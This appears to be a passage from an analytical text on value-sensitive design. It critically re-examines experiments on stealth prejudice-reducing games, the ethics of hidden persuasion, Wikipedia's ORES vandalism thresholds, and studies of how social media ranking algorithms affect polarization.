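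Kaufman and Flanagan recruited 309 pupils aged 12 to 14 from schools in New England and had them play in groups of four to six. In the bias version, five of the 12 moment cards involved bias against girls. The neutral version replaced those five cards and kept the other seven in the same positions. Pupils in the control condition answered the questionnaire before playing.

In the questionnaire, pupils saw three female and three male faces and gave each a job from a list of six. After the bias version, 58% made a woman the scientist, compared with 18% after the neutral version and 25% in the control condition. Pupils who ignored sex would choose a woman half the time, so the bias version brought the figure close to chance. Pupils also ranked possible responses to scenes of prejudice. Of those who had played the bias version, 68% ranked an assertive response first, such as explaining that girls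 are just as good at maths, compared with 35% of the others.

This is a good design. The two versions differed in only five cards, so the difference in results must come from those cards or from chance. Because pupils who play together influence one another, Kaufman and Flanagan averaged the answers within each of the 56 groups and analysed the groups instead of the individuals.

*Creating Stealth Game Interventions for Attitude and Behavior Change* (Kaufman, Flanagan and Seidman, 2015) describes a threefold increase in players' likelihood of associating women with science. Nobody tested the pupils before they played, so this figure is a ratio between two groups of pupils, 58% to 18%. Compared with the control condition, the ratio is about 2.3. Pupils who have just discussed an insulting T-shirt may also think of women scientists because the subject is fresh in their minds, or because they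 have guessed what the researchers hope to see.

### Why hide the purpose?

Kaufman and Flanagan argue that a game changes attitudes more effectively when its designers build the message into the play without making it the obvious point, an approach they call embedded design. They give several reasons from psychology. People who notice an attempt to change their minds tend to resist it, even when they already agree, a response called reactance. People also think they are less biased than others, so they see little need for a game that would correct them. Information can also backfire, as it did at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where signs telling visitors how often people stole the petrified wood led to more theft.

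The designers describe three ways to embed a message. They can mix serious content with unrelated jokes, as in Awkward Moment. They can obscure the game's purpose by choosing a genre that players don't expect to be educational, or by describing the game neutrally. Or they can use fiction to distance players from the subject. For example, a version of the vaccination game about a zombie plague made players value vaccination about as much as the realistic version did, and left them with more empathy for people with infectious diseases.

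To test the effect of mixing bias cards with other cards, Kaufman and Flanagan gave 232 pupils in 48 groups one of three games: Awkward Moment with five bias cards out of 12, Awkward Moment with nine out of 12, or Apples to Apples, a party game with similar rules and no openly bias-related content. This time they measured perspective-taking, the ability to adopt another person's point of view. Each pupil drew a capital E on their own forehead, and the researchers checked whether someone facing the pupil could read it. Someone facing them could read the E for 89% of pupils who had played with five bias cards, 63% of those who had played with nine and 29% of those who had played Apples to Apples. Pupils who had played with five bias cards also did best on a second task, judging how an email would sound to someone who lacked part of the story.

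The comparison was partly meant to check whether pupils were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Nine bias cards make the purpose more obvious than five, so if pupils were doing this, the deck with nine should have had the larger effect, but it had the smaller one. However, the pupils did not repeat the task with the faces and jobs, so the experiment does not show that mixing matters for stereotypes about scientists.

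The statistics are also weaker than they look. Kaufman and Flanagan report p-values below .05, the usual threshold for significance, for both tasks. A p-value below .05 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in 20. Recalculating the p-values from their published test statistics, based on three games, gives about .07 for the forehead drawing and just over .05 for the email. Those tests compare all three games at once, and the low scores after Apples to Apples contribute a good deal to the result. The theory depends on the difference between five bias cards and nine, for which they report no separate test.

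### Buffalo

Buffalo hides its purpose more thoroughly, and most play-testers took it for a game about memory or popular culture. Players turn over an adjective card and a noun card and race to name a real or fictional person who fits both, such as a "tattooed visionary" or a "wheelchair-dependent athlete". The designers hoped that thinking of many people who defy expectations would loosen players' stereotypes. Coders who classified 1,000 random pairs of cards judged that 39% contradicted a stereotype, 20% matched one and 41% did neither.

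In the first experiment, 193 students aged 18 to 26 filled in a questionnaire either after playing 25 rounds or before playing. They rated how alike the members of their most important social groups were. People who see more variety in their groups tend to be more tolerant of outsiders. The students also rated how far they agreed with 20 statements such as "I can see myself fitting into many groups". In the second experiment, 201 high school pupils answered questions about how much they personally wanted to avoid being prejudiced. All scores are on a nine-point scale.

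| Measure | After playing | Before playing | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety seen among one's own groups | 6.5 | 4.8 | below .04 |
| Agreement with inclusive statements | 6.92 | 6.02 | below .06 |
| Motivation to avoid prejudice | 7.36 | 6.35 | below .03 |

The comparison is less informative than the one for Awkward Moment because the control group had not yet played a game. People who have just been laughing with friends may feel warmer towards others in general, regardless of what the cards said. A control group that played Buffalo without the surprising pairs would have tested the designers' idea much better.

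The first two rows also contain a mistake. Kaufman and Flanagan report F = 4.87 for both, yet they call one result significant and the other marginal. Two results with the same F value and the same number of groups should have the same p-value. For the inclusive statements, the F calculated from the published means and standard deviations is about 3.9, with a p-value of about .055. This fits the marginal result, so Kaufman and Flanagan probably copied the wrong F value. For the other measure, the same calculation produces an F of nearly 18, so at least one of the published figures for that measure must be wrong too. These errors make it hard to know how large Buffalo's effect was, though they don't show that it had none.

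### Pilot tests of a label

Kaufman and Flanagan tested the value of secrecy more directly in two pilot studies with pupils aged 12 to 14. They kept each game the same but varied how they described it. They told some groups that Awkward Moment was about "awkward social situations" and others that it was about "awkward social stereotypes". For Buffalo, the descriptions were "pop culture knowledge" and "pop culture stereotypes".

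Among the 20 groups that played Awkward Moment, those with the neutral description had more fun, rating the game 6.58 against 5.60. They also made a woman the scientist more often, 57% of the time against 30% (p < .09). Among the 26 groups that played Buffalo, those with the neutral description agreed more with the inclusive statements, 6.05 against 5.11 (p < .06). Of the five differences reported in the two pilots, only the one in fun was significant at the usual .05 level.

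All five differences favour the neutral description, which is some support for embedding. But 46 groups and mostly marginal results are too little to "confirm", as Kaufman and Flanagan write, that the games' impact depends on players not finding them preachy. Besides revealing a purpose, the label also named a topic, and pupils who hear that Buffalo is about pop culture stereotypes may reasonably start naming stereotyped characters. To test disclosure itself, researchers would have to tell players that the designers made the game to reduce prejudice.

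Kaufman and colleagues cite more of their own experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, adults who played a workplace version of Awkward Moment with too many bias cards felt "fed up" and were less concerned about bias than people who played the mixed version or no game. In another, boys played princesses competing for a throne in the board game Monarch. Boys who learned that their characters were princesses only after several rounds identified with the characters more and later rejected more stereotypes about women.

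### POX as a board game and on a tablet

POX: Save the People began in 2010, when a public health organisation in New Hampshire asked the laboratory for a game about vaccines. The board has 81 spaces, each representing a person. Two people start infected, and six others, such as babies and cancer patients, are too vulnerable to be vaccinated. Players draw cards that spread the disease or start a new outbreak. After each spread, they may vaccinate three people or cure one. They win by surrounding the infected people with vaccinated ones before too many die.

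In *Playing the System* (Kaufman and Flanagan, 2016), 88 pupils aged 11 to 17 took part in pairs. Some played the board game, some played a nearly identical version on an iPad, and a control group answered the questions before playing. The rules and card order were the same in both versions, so comparing them can help show whether the medium changes the value a game conveys.

One task measured systems thinking, the ability to understand how the parts of a system affect one another. Pupils saw a graph of people entering and leaving a shop and answered four questions, such as when the shop was fullest. In the other task, they imagined running the World Health Organization and divided $10,000 between vaccinating people and finding a cure. The table gives the average for the pairs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

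| Outcome | Control (15 pairs) | Tablet (15 pairs) | Board game (14 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems thinking, out of 4 | 1.53 (1.13) | 2.14 (1.02) | 2.58 (0.79) |
| Dollars for vaccination minus dollars for a cure | −77 (2,100) | 1,486 (5,121) | 3,929 (4,047) |

The control pairs divided the money almost equally, while the board-game pairs gave about $7,000 to vaccination. On both tasks, the board game did significantly better than the control condition, but the tablet version did not. Kaufman and Flanagan concluded that the platform significantly affected what players got out of the game.

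That conclusion does not follow. Players of the tablet version also scored higher than those in the control condition on both tasks, but by less. One version's effect can be statistically significant and the other's narrowly miss significance even when the two effects hardly differ. Finding out whether the board game did better than the tablet requires comparing them directly, which the paper does for how people played but not for systems thinking or the money.

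Anyone can make the comparison from the published figures by dividing the difference between the two averages by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance:

- Systems thinking: t = (2.58 − 2.14) / √(0.79²/14 + 1.02²/15) = 0.44 / 0.338 = 1.30
- Money: t = (3,928.57 − 1,485.71) / √(4,047.11²/14 + 5,121.13²/15) = 2,442.86 / 1,708 = 1.43

With this many pairs, t would have to reach about 2.05 to be significant. The p-values are roughly .20 and .16, so the experiment doesn't establish that the board game taught more or made players value vaccination more than the tablet did. It also doesn't show that the two are equally good, because with about 15 pairs each it could easily have missed a real difference.

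The evidence that people played differently is better. Board-game pairs took about 15 minutes and tablet pairs about 10, for a similar number of turns. Board-game pairs exchanged an average of 157 words per turn, compared with 79 on the tablet, and more often discussed the reasons for a move or its likely effects. Four of six board-game pairs won, compared with one of six tablet pairs. This sample was also small. The paper implies that the comparisons of time and talk include every pair, but the published averages reproduce its test statistics only if each condition had six pairs. Even so, differences in time and talk this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

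An earlier report on the project, *Lost in Translation* (Kaufman and Flanagan, 2013), is more cautious about the explanation. The designers had not predicted a difference between the versions. To make the comparison fair, they had also removed features from an existing tablet game, including sounds, the automatic placing of infections and a display of possible moves. Players found the stripped-down version more complicated than the board game. The experiment did not test how the complete tablet game compares with the board game, which a designer choosing between the two would want to know. Later, in *Digital Divide* (Kaufman and Flanagan, 2017), the designers wrote that moving to a digital format had "profoundly impacted" the game's effect.

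It is also unclear whether the way pupils divided the money reflected their values. The rules let players vaccinate three people for the price of curing one. A pupil who then gives most of the $10,000 to vaccination may care more about prevention, or may just be applying the prices learned in the game. Researchers could separate these explanations by making vaccination and cure cost the same per person and seeing whether players still favoured vaccination.

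### What other researchers have found

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the experiments on Awkward Moment, Buffalo or POX. Replication matters more than usual here because the designers tested their own games. Mary Flanagan, LLC also publishes the two party games, Awkward Moment and Buffalo, and sells them online, according to a 2015 press release from Dartmouth, the university that houses the laboratory. This commercial interest does not make the results wrong, but it is another reason to have them checked independently.

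Studies of other games suggest that some effect is plausible. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of randomised trials of digital health games. In the 16 trials with usable data on attitudes, players scored half a standard deviation higher than people who had ordinary education or none. The average effect was 0.53 standard deviations for games played over several sessions and 0.30 for games played once. Huang, Wu and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on attitudes as low to moderate.

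The effect varies widely around this average. Huang and colleagues estimate that the effect of a new game could lie between −0.42 and 1.43, so a designer cannot assume that a particular game will help. The vaccination games they list had mixed results. One in Singapore improved attitudes no more than the comparison material did, and one in Italy raised people's intention to vaccinate without significantly changing their attitude. The review covered only digital games, so its findings may not hold for card games or the board version of POX.

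Meta-analyses closer to the subject of prejudice find smaller effects. In *Video games and attitude change*, Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023) found that games that tell a story had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations on attitudes that people state openly and 0.36 on implicit attitudes, which researchers infer indirectly, for example from reaction times. They judged half the studies to be at high risk of bias. In *Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?*, Bianchi (2024) found an average effect of 0.25 for digital contact between social groups. Effects were weaker when people met a computer-controlled character or played as a member of the other group than when they communicated with real people.

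For comparison, Kaufman and Flanagan report effects of 1.08 and 1.24 standard deviations for the POX board game against the control condition. Part of the gap arises because averages of pairs vary less than individual scores, which makes the same difference look larger in standard deviations. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects. The true effects of these games, if there are any, are therefore probably much smaller than the published ones.

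The effects may also be short-lived. Kaufman and Flanagan gave their questionnaires immediately after play and did not follow anyone up, so their results don't show whether the effects lasted. Lai and colleagues' *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* tested nine brief interventions, one of them a sham, on 6,321 people. All nine, including the sham, immediately reduced implicit racial preferences, but none still had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days. These interventions were not party games, and neither Awkward Moment nor Buffalo was tested for effects on implicit preference. Still, a game's effect on which scientist a 12-year-old chooses minutes after playing could fade just as quickly.

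Other experiments cast doubt on the need for secrecy. In *Play to Win Over* (2018), 237 people either played a game about forced labour in the cotton fields of Uzbekistan or watched a video on the same subject. *Play to Win Over* found that attitudes changed more among people who were aware of the game's intent, the opposite of what embedding would predict. The experiment did not assign awareness at random, so the result may only mean that attentive players both noticed the message and accepted it. In *A Path Out* (Cross, Atherton and Stiff, 2025), people spent 30 minutes playing as a Syrian refugee, so they could hardly have missed what the game was about. They still reported less prejudice and more empathy towards refugees than people who played a mechanically similar game on another subject, though the change in implicit attitudes was not significant.

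*A game of persuasion* (2023), an experiment with 310 people, varied whether the description of a game about migrants hid or stated its persuasive aim. Descriptions that stated the aim openly and promised a meaningful experience were the most effective at attracting interest and getting people to choose the game. This weakens one practical argument for hiding the aim, that an honest description would put people off. The experiment does not show whether openness changes attitudes.

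Embedding may still work better for some subjects. *Video Games, Prejudice, and Intercultural Competence*, a systematic review of 24 experiments, found the most consistent benefits in games where players cooperate or take on a character. The effects of games with content about bias depended on its moral framing. Pupils might well resist a lesson about sexism if they feel accused of it, while people with no strong opinions about Uzbek cotton would accept a lesson on that subject. A large experiment could settle this by telling randomly chosen players the full purpose of Awkward Moment and testing everyone again a month later.

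### Persuading people without telling them

Kaufman and colleagues deliberately left the aims of Awkward Moment and Buffalo off the box and out of the instructions. They write that embedding "circumvents players' psychological defenses". Circumventing those defences is hard to reconcile with autonomy, because people use them to decide who may influence them. Leaving out the aims also fails the disclosure criterion of informed consent. People who buy Buffalo have agreed to play a trivia game, but they haven't agreed to let its designers try to change their attitudes, and without disclosure they have no real chance to decline.

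Participants in the experiments had more safeguards than people who buy the games in shops. A university committee approved the experiments, and participants gave written consent, as did the parents of the younger ones. Even so, Kaufman and Flanagan say they never told participants in the Buffalo experiments what the game was for. In many psychology studies, researchers don't explain the purpose until afterwards, because knowing it would spoil the result. Players of a game on sale get no such explanation unless its designers provide one.

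The designers would probably reply that every game influences its players, and that players are hardly ever told how. On Flanagan and Nissenbaum's view of unintended values, a trivia game full of the usual famous people would also affect how players think, perhaps for the worse. Novelists and film-makers try to change minds without stating their aims. Nobody has to play Buffalo, the cards are in plain view, and most players would endorse its aim. The designers could add that they have published their methods and that the university has publicised them, so anyone curious can find out.

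This reply is partly convincing, since designers cannot avoid influencing players, and people who pick up a novel do not expect a list of its intended effects. But choosing a technique because it gets past people's resistance is different from simply influencing them. The technique works equally well whether the designer wants to reduce prejudice or recruit for a political party, and players who cannot see the aim cannot tell which it is. The appeal to a good cause also assumes that the cause is good, which players are supposed to judge for themselves. Publishing the method in a journal informs researchers, but few 12-year-olds or their parents will read it.

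Hiding a game's purpose from players creates a value tension between autonomy and fairness, which designers could reduce without giving up either. They could state the purpose on a sheet inside the box for players to read after the first game, or tell parents and teachers in advance and let them decide. The effect would be weaker on people who already know the purpose, which matters because the designers want people to play repeatedly. The pilot studies are too small to show how much weaker it would be. Anyone who wants to override players' informed consent to get a stronger effect should at least have evidence that secrecy produces one.

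## Ranking algorithms at Wikipedia and on social media

Unlike the designers of a card game such as Buffalo, who choose every card themselves, the designers of a machine-learning system choose what it should learn to predict and what happens to people as a result. Either choice can favour one value over another. Researchers have adapted value-sensitive design to such systems at Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles and argue about the software in public. On social media, experimenters have changed how an algorithm ranks posts and measured how people respond.

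### Value-sensitive algorithm design

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, including vandals, so volunteers wrote programs that find bad edits and help people undo them. The programs were efficient, but they undid the first edits of many well-meaning newcomers who were still learning the rules. Newcomers left in large numbers, which slowed Wikipedia's growth. The programs did well on ordinary measures of accuracy, but they worked against the community's existing policy, "don't bite the newcomers".

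*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to avoid such results. Early in the design process, developers work with the people an algorithm will affect to learn what they value. They then base specific design choices on those values. Finally, they evaluate whether people accept the algorithm and how it affects them, as well as how accurate it is.

The team tried this on WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia editors who work together and help newcomers settle in. English Wikipedia had about 2,000 of them, and the team built a tool that recommended new editors to their organisers. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) describes the work as having five stages and combining conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The last stage evaluated acceptance, accuracy and effects on stakeholders. In principle this adds little to Friedman's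 method, but a team that has to evaluate those effects is less likely to stop at accuracy. For example, a recommender could score well on accuracy by picking only newcomers who would have stayed anyway.

Later researchers used the approach to study how to rank Wikipedia's articles by importance. *We Need a Woman in Music* (2022) reports that PageRank, which rates a page by the links it receives, was the most common measure, used in 14 of more than 50 studies. Counting page views might make sense if the aim is to serve readers. An editor who wants Wikipedia to cover neglected subjects would need a different measure, because articles on those subjects may have few links and few readers.

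### What editors wanted from ORES

ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, predicted the quality of Wikipedia articles and edits, including how likely an edit was to be damaging. Aaron Halfaker of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, created it, and it went online in 2015. Editors rarely used it directly. Other developers built its scores into their tools, which might highlight suspicious edits in a list or put the worst ones first.

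Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people about ORES: seven editors, two volunteer developers, two outside researchers and five people who had worked at the foundation or on ORES itself. They identified five values that people in different roles shared. ORES and the tools built on it should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to people, suit different ways of working, encourage a wide range of editors to take part, and help the community know which people and algorithms to trust. Halfaker also wanted anyone to be able to reproduce the scores later, and he wanted other people to experiment with them.

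Smith and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious conflicts between the groups. Their sample may partly explain this. They acknowledge that newcomers were especially hard to recruit, and even the newcomer they quote had made about 300 edits. People who gave up after someone undid their first edit had the most to complain about, but they had already left. Halfaker was both an interviewee and a co-author, though he took no part in analysing the interviews or writing up the results.

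The shared values conflicted. Huggle, a popular tool, lets volunteers undo bad edits quickly but has no button for correcting them, so reviewers often undo an edit that needed only a small change. This saves reviewers effort, but the person who made the edit learns only that someone rejected it.

### A threshold that decides between values

A tool that uses such scores flags an edit as probable vandalism if its score is above a set threshold. The table gives invented figures for a day with 10,000 edits, of which 400 are vandalism, 1,000 are good edits by newcomers and 8,600 are good edits by experienced editors.

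| Invented figures | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism flagged, out of 400 | 360 | 240 |
| Newcomers' good edits flagged, out of 1,000 | 120 | 16 |
| Experienced editors' good edits flagged, out of 8,600 | 20 | 4 |
| Share of flagged edits that are vandalism (precision) | 72% | 92% |
| Edits classified correctly | 98.2% | 98.2% |

These thresholds are equally accurate, because each gets 180 edits wrong. The lower one catches 120 more cases of vandalism but wrongly flags 120 more good edits, 104 of them by newcomers. A developer choosing between them therefore has to judge whether it is worse to miss one case of vandalism or to wrongly flag one good edit.

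The same judgement can be written as a formula. Suppose that the score *p* is the true probability that an edit is vandalism, that missing vandalism does harm *m*, and that wrongly flagging a good edit does harm *w*. Flagging does less expected harm than leaving the edit alone when (1 − *p*)*w* < *pm*, or *p* > *w*/(*w* + *m*). The model can supply only *p*, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge *w* and *m*. Someone who thinks a wrong flag is three times as bad as missed vandalism should set the threshold at 0.75. Someone who thinks missed vandalism is three times as bad, perhaps because the vandals are inventing crimes by living people, should set it at 0.25.

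The harm a wrong flag does depends on what happens next, so different tools can reasonably use different thresholds. Editors told Smith and colleagues that they preferred tools to flag too many edits rather than too few, since a person would check each one before acting. ClueBot, a separate program that undoes edits without human review, acts only when vandalism is nearly certain.

On Spanish Wikipedia, the developer of Patrobot set it to instantly undo any edit that the raw ORES score suggested was more likely than not to be vandalism. The score was not a true probability, however, and three of every four reversals at that threshold were mistakes. Patrobot ran for weeks, and the community could not turn it off. Halfaker said the developer should have chosen an acceptable precision first, then caught as much vandalism as that allowed. The case also brought his wish for experiments into conflict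 with the community's values, because the openness that let anyone build on ORES had made Patrobot possible.

Smith and colleagues recommend that the people affected, not only developers, choose the thresholds. This is better than a hidden default, but the editors who adjust a threshold are usually reviewing other people's work, and the newcomers whose edits they review can't adjust it. A product manager at the foundation suggested telling newcomers when an algorithm had undone their edit and how to appeal to a person. ORES also offered a filter that separated bad edits made in good faith from deliberate damage. With that filter, one volunteer could help newcomers while another dealt with vandals. This eases the conflict without anyone having to decide the ratio of *w* to *m*.

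The ORES study documents what some committed Wikipedians valued, but it does not measure whether a different threshold would have kept more newcomers. Testing that would take an experiment. Social media researchers have run such experiments on ranking.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

A social media platform has far more posts than anyone will read. Most platforms rank them by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a person is to react to each post. Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used predictions of ten types of engagement, including replying to a post, sharing it and spending at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

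A simple way to combine such predictions is to multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a garden and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking an insult aimed at a politician and a 5% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies count equally, the garden scores 0.11 and the insult 0.09, so the garden ranks first. If any reply, furious or friendly, counts ten times as much as a like, the garden scores 0.20 and the insult 0.54, so the insult ranks first.

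Engineers who rank posts this way treat what people do as evidence of what they want. That evidence can mislead, because people also look at things they may not want to see, such as car crashes.

### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

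The posts Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) than the most recent posts. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17). They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (0.06), but among political posts they preferred the most recent ones (0.18). In Twitter's internal tests, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform. So for political posts, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted to see.

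In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 posts per person by whether that person said they wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer posts from the other side. Ranking posts by users' stated wishes serves their autonomy, but it may do little for relations between political opponents.

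The researchers also tried using hostility to break ties between posts that a user rated equally. In their data, this greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side. But they had only about 20 posts per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already chosen half of them. Twitter could have searched a much larger pool for polite posts from the other side.

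These measurements show how people felt immediately after reading a post, not their lasting attitudes. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey.

### Writing democratic values into a ranking

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) chose a value first and then built a ranking to serve it. They used the political science concept of anti-democratic attitudes, which has eight parts, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each part, according to how far a post would promote the attitude, and added up the ratings. This approach works in the opposite direction from value-sensitive algorithm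 design, because the value came from academic literature rather than from the people who would use the feed.

In March 2023 the team randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds or to no feed. The feeds drew on the same pool of posts, and those assigned to a feed read 60 posts on a mock website. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares each group's animosity with that of people who saw the feed ranked by engagement.

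| Condition | Difference in animosity | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | below .001 |
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −4.97 | .02 |
| Newest posts first | −4.82 | .02 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.48 | .04 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.21 | .10 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −0.95 | .65 |

A democratic ranking, which moved anti-democratic posts to the bottom, lowered animosity by 0.25 standard deviations compared with engagement ranking. Sorting the posts by date did about as well, with a difference of only 0.17 points between the two feeds. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against engagement ranking, but not evidence that the democratic ranking is better than a chronological one. People who read no political posts had the lowest animosity, though the difference between them and the democratic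 ranking group was not significant.

Jia and colleagues planned to correct for making many comparisons, but their reported p-values match an uncorrected test. With a correction for all 21 pairs of conditions, only two differences would remain significant, and both involve having no feed. A follow-up experiment with 558 people makes the result more credible. It replaced the human ratings with ratings by GPT-4, a language model, and again found an effect of 0.25 compared with engagement ranking.

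GPT-4's total scores agreed well with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.75). Agreement was good on hostility towards the other party but no better than chance on support for undemocratic practices. The instructions for that category may partly explain the poor agreement. A post that did not support undemocratic practices still got a 2 if it contained partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration. To get a 3, a post had to support such practices, call people names and be emotional or exaggerated. The rules did not cover a calm, polite post arguing that a party should ignore an election result. In Van de Poel's terms, the bottom-level requirement partly measured tone, although the top-level value was democracy.

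None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that vote for the other party. The democratic ranking made people less hostile than engagement ranking did, which is worthwhile, but the term "democratic values" overstates what it changed.

### Moving hostile posts on X

An experiment on a mock website cannot show what would happen in people's own feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded, had a language model score the political posts, and reordered the feed before the user saw it. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the same eight attitudes. Such posts made up about a tenth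 of what participants normally saw.

The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days with their usual feeds, they spent a week in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts at random positions.

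The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale of 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval only just excludes zero, but the two results are more convincing together because the researchers had registered their plan in advance and found effects of similar size in opposite directions. Short surveys inside the feed showed shifts in the same directions. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version that *Science* published in November 2025, summarises the shift as two points in each direction.

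Two degrees is a small change, though Piccardi and colleagues point out that it equals about three years of growth in hostility between the US parties. That comparison somewhat overstates the result, since the national trend has lasted and nobody knows whether the experiment's effect lasted through the following week. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in the in-feed surveys but not in the final one.

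Demoting hostile posts did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. A company might still lose some engagement, because the study could have missed small changes. The participants were also unusual in that they used X on a computer and had feeds that were at least 5% political.

Chenyan Jia, who worked on both projects, told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything" because removal might raise concerns about censorship. Someone who kept scrolling could still reach the demoted posts, but people in the reduced-exposure group saw 91% fewer hostile political posts than their control group, so for most readers demotion came close to removal. In the earlier experiment, blurring posts worried people about free speech much more than demoting them did, even though readers could see the blur and decide for themselves whether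 to view the post.

### Changed feeds and unchanged attitudes

Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no such effect. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the usual algorithm to a feed that put the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

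*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Showing users less content from like-minded sources did not detectably change their attitudes either. Another experiment in the collaboration reduced reshared posts and had the same result, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

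These results do not contradict the experiment on X. Sorting by date changes many things at once, and some of these changes, such as more untrustworthy content and less incivility, may offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only the posts they expected to cause hostility, and changed it drastically. The platforms and elections also differed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effects of both starting and stopping its use.

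People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index rose by 0.02, whereas it would have fallen by 0.12 if switching off had reversed the effect of switching on. The difference between a rise of 0.02 and a fall of 0.12, calculated from the published estimates, is about 2.9 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

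Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and people who already followed such accounts kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. If something similar happened on Facebook, the Meta experiments came too late to detect the algorithm's effect. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure, so the explanation remains uncertain.

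Neither switch detectably changed hostility between the parties. An algorithm can apparently change people's opinions on particular issues without making them dislike their opponents more, so researchers who measure only hostility could miss a political effect.

### What an experiment on ranking can isolate

To measure the effect of a ranking, researchers have to compare similar groups of users who are shown the same posts in different orders. Random assignment makes the groups similar, much as rotating the notices did in the German experiments on cookie consent. If one feed contains posts that the other lacks, those posts may also affect the results. Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of X's whole algorithm, which both reorders posts and adds some from accounts that users do not follow, so they cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of the added posts.

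When similar groups have the same posts available in a different order, any difference between the groups must come from the order or from chance. People still end up reading different posts, because they stop scrolling at some point, but this is how ranking affects them. The experiment that moved hostile posts down people's own X feeds fits this description best. The experiment that added hostile posts fits less well, because the extension took them from other participants' feeds. Both experiments changed a few hundred feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, people might write fewer of them, and the effect could be much larger than two degrees.

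An experiment like this shows how a ranking affects people, but designers need a further argument about how it should affect them. Piccardi and colleagues found how to make people feel either warmer or colder towards the other party, so a campaign that wanted more hostility could use the same results. The researchers' preference for warmth is easy to share, but it comes from their views about democracy rather than their data.

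That preference is also open to dispute in particular cases. One of the eight attitudes is opposition to cooperation between the parties, but a voter may have good reasons to oppose a particular compromise. People may also be right to feel colder towards a party whose leaders refuse to accept an election result, and a thermometer rating does not measure whether such feelings are justified.

Ranking posts chronologically also involves a choice between values. On Facebook, chronological order showed users less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources, so someone who prefers it has to decide which matters more. Ranking by stated preferences shows users more of what they say they want, including attacks on their opponents. Jia and colleagues suggest that the public could help choose among such values, but their experiments did not test a way of doing so.

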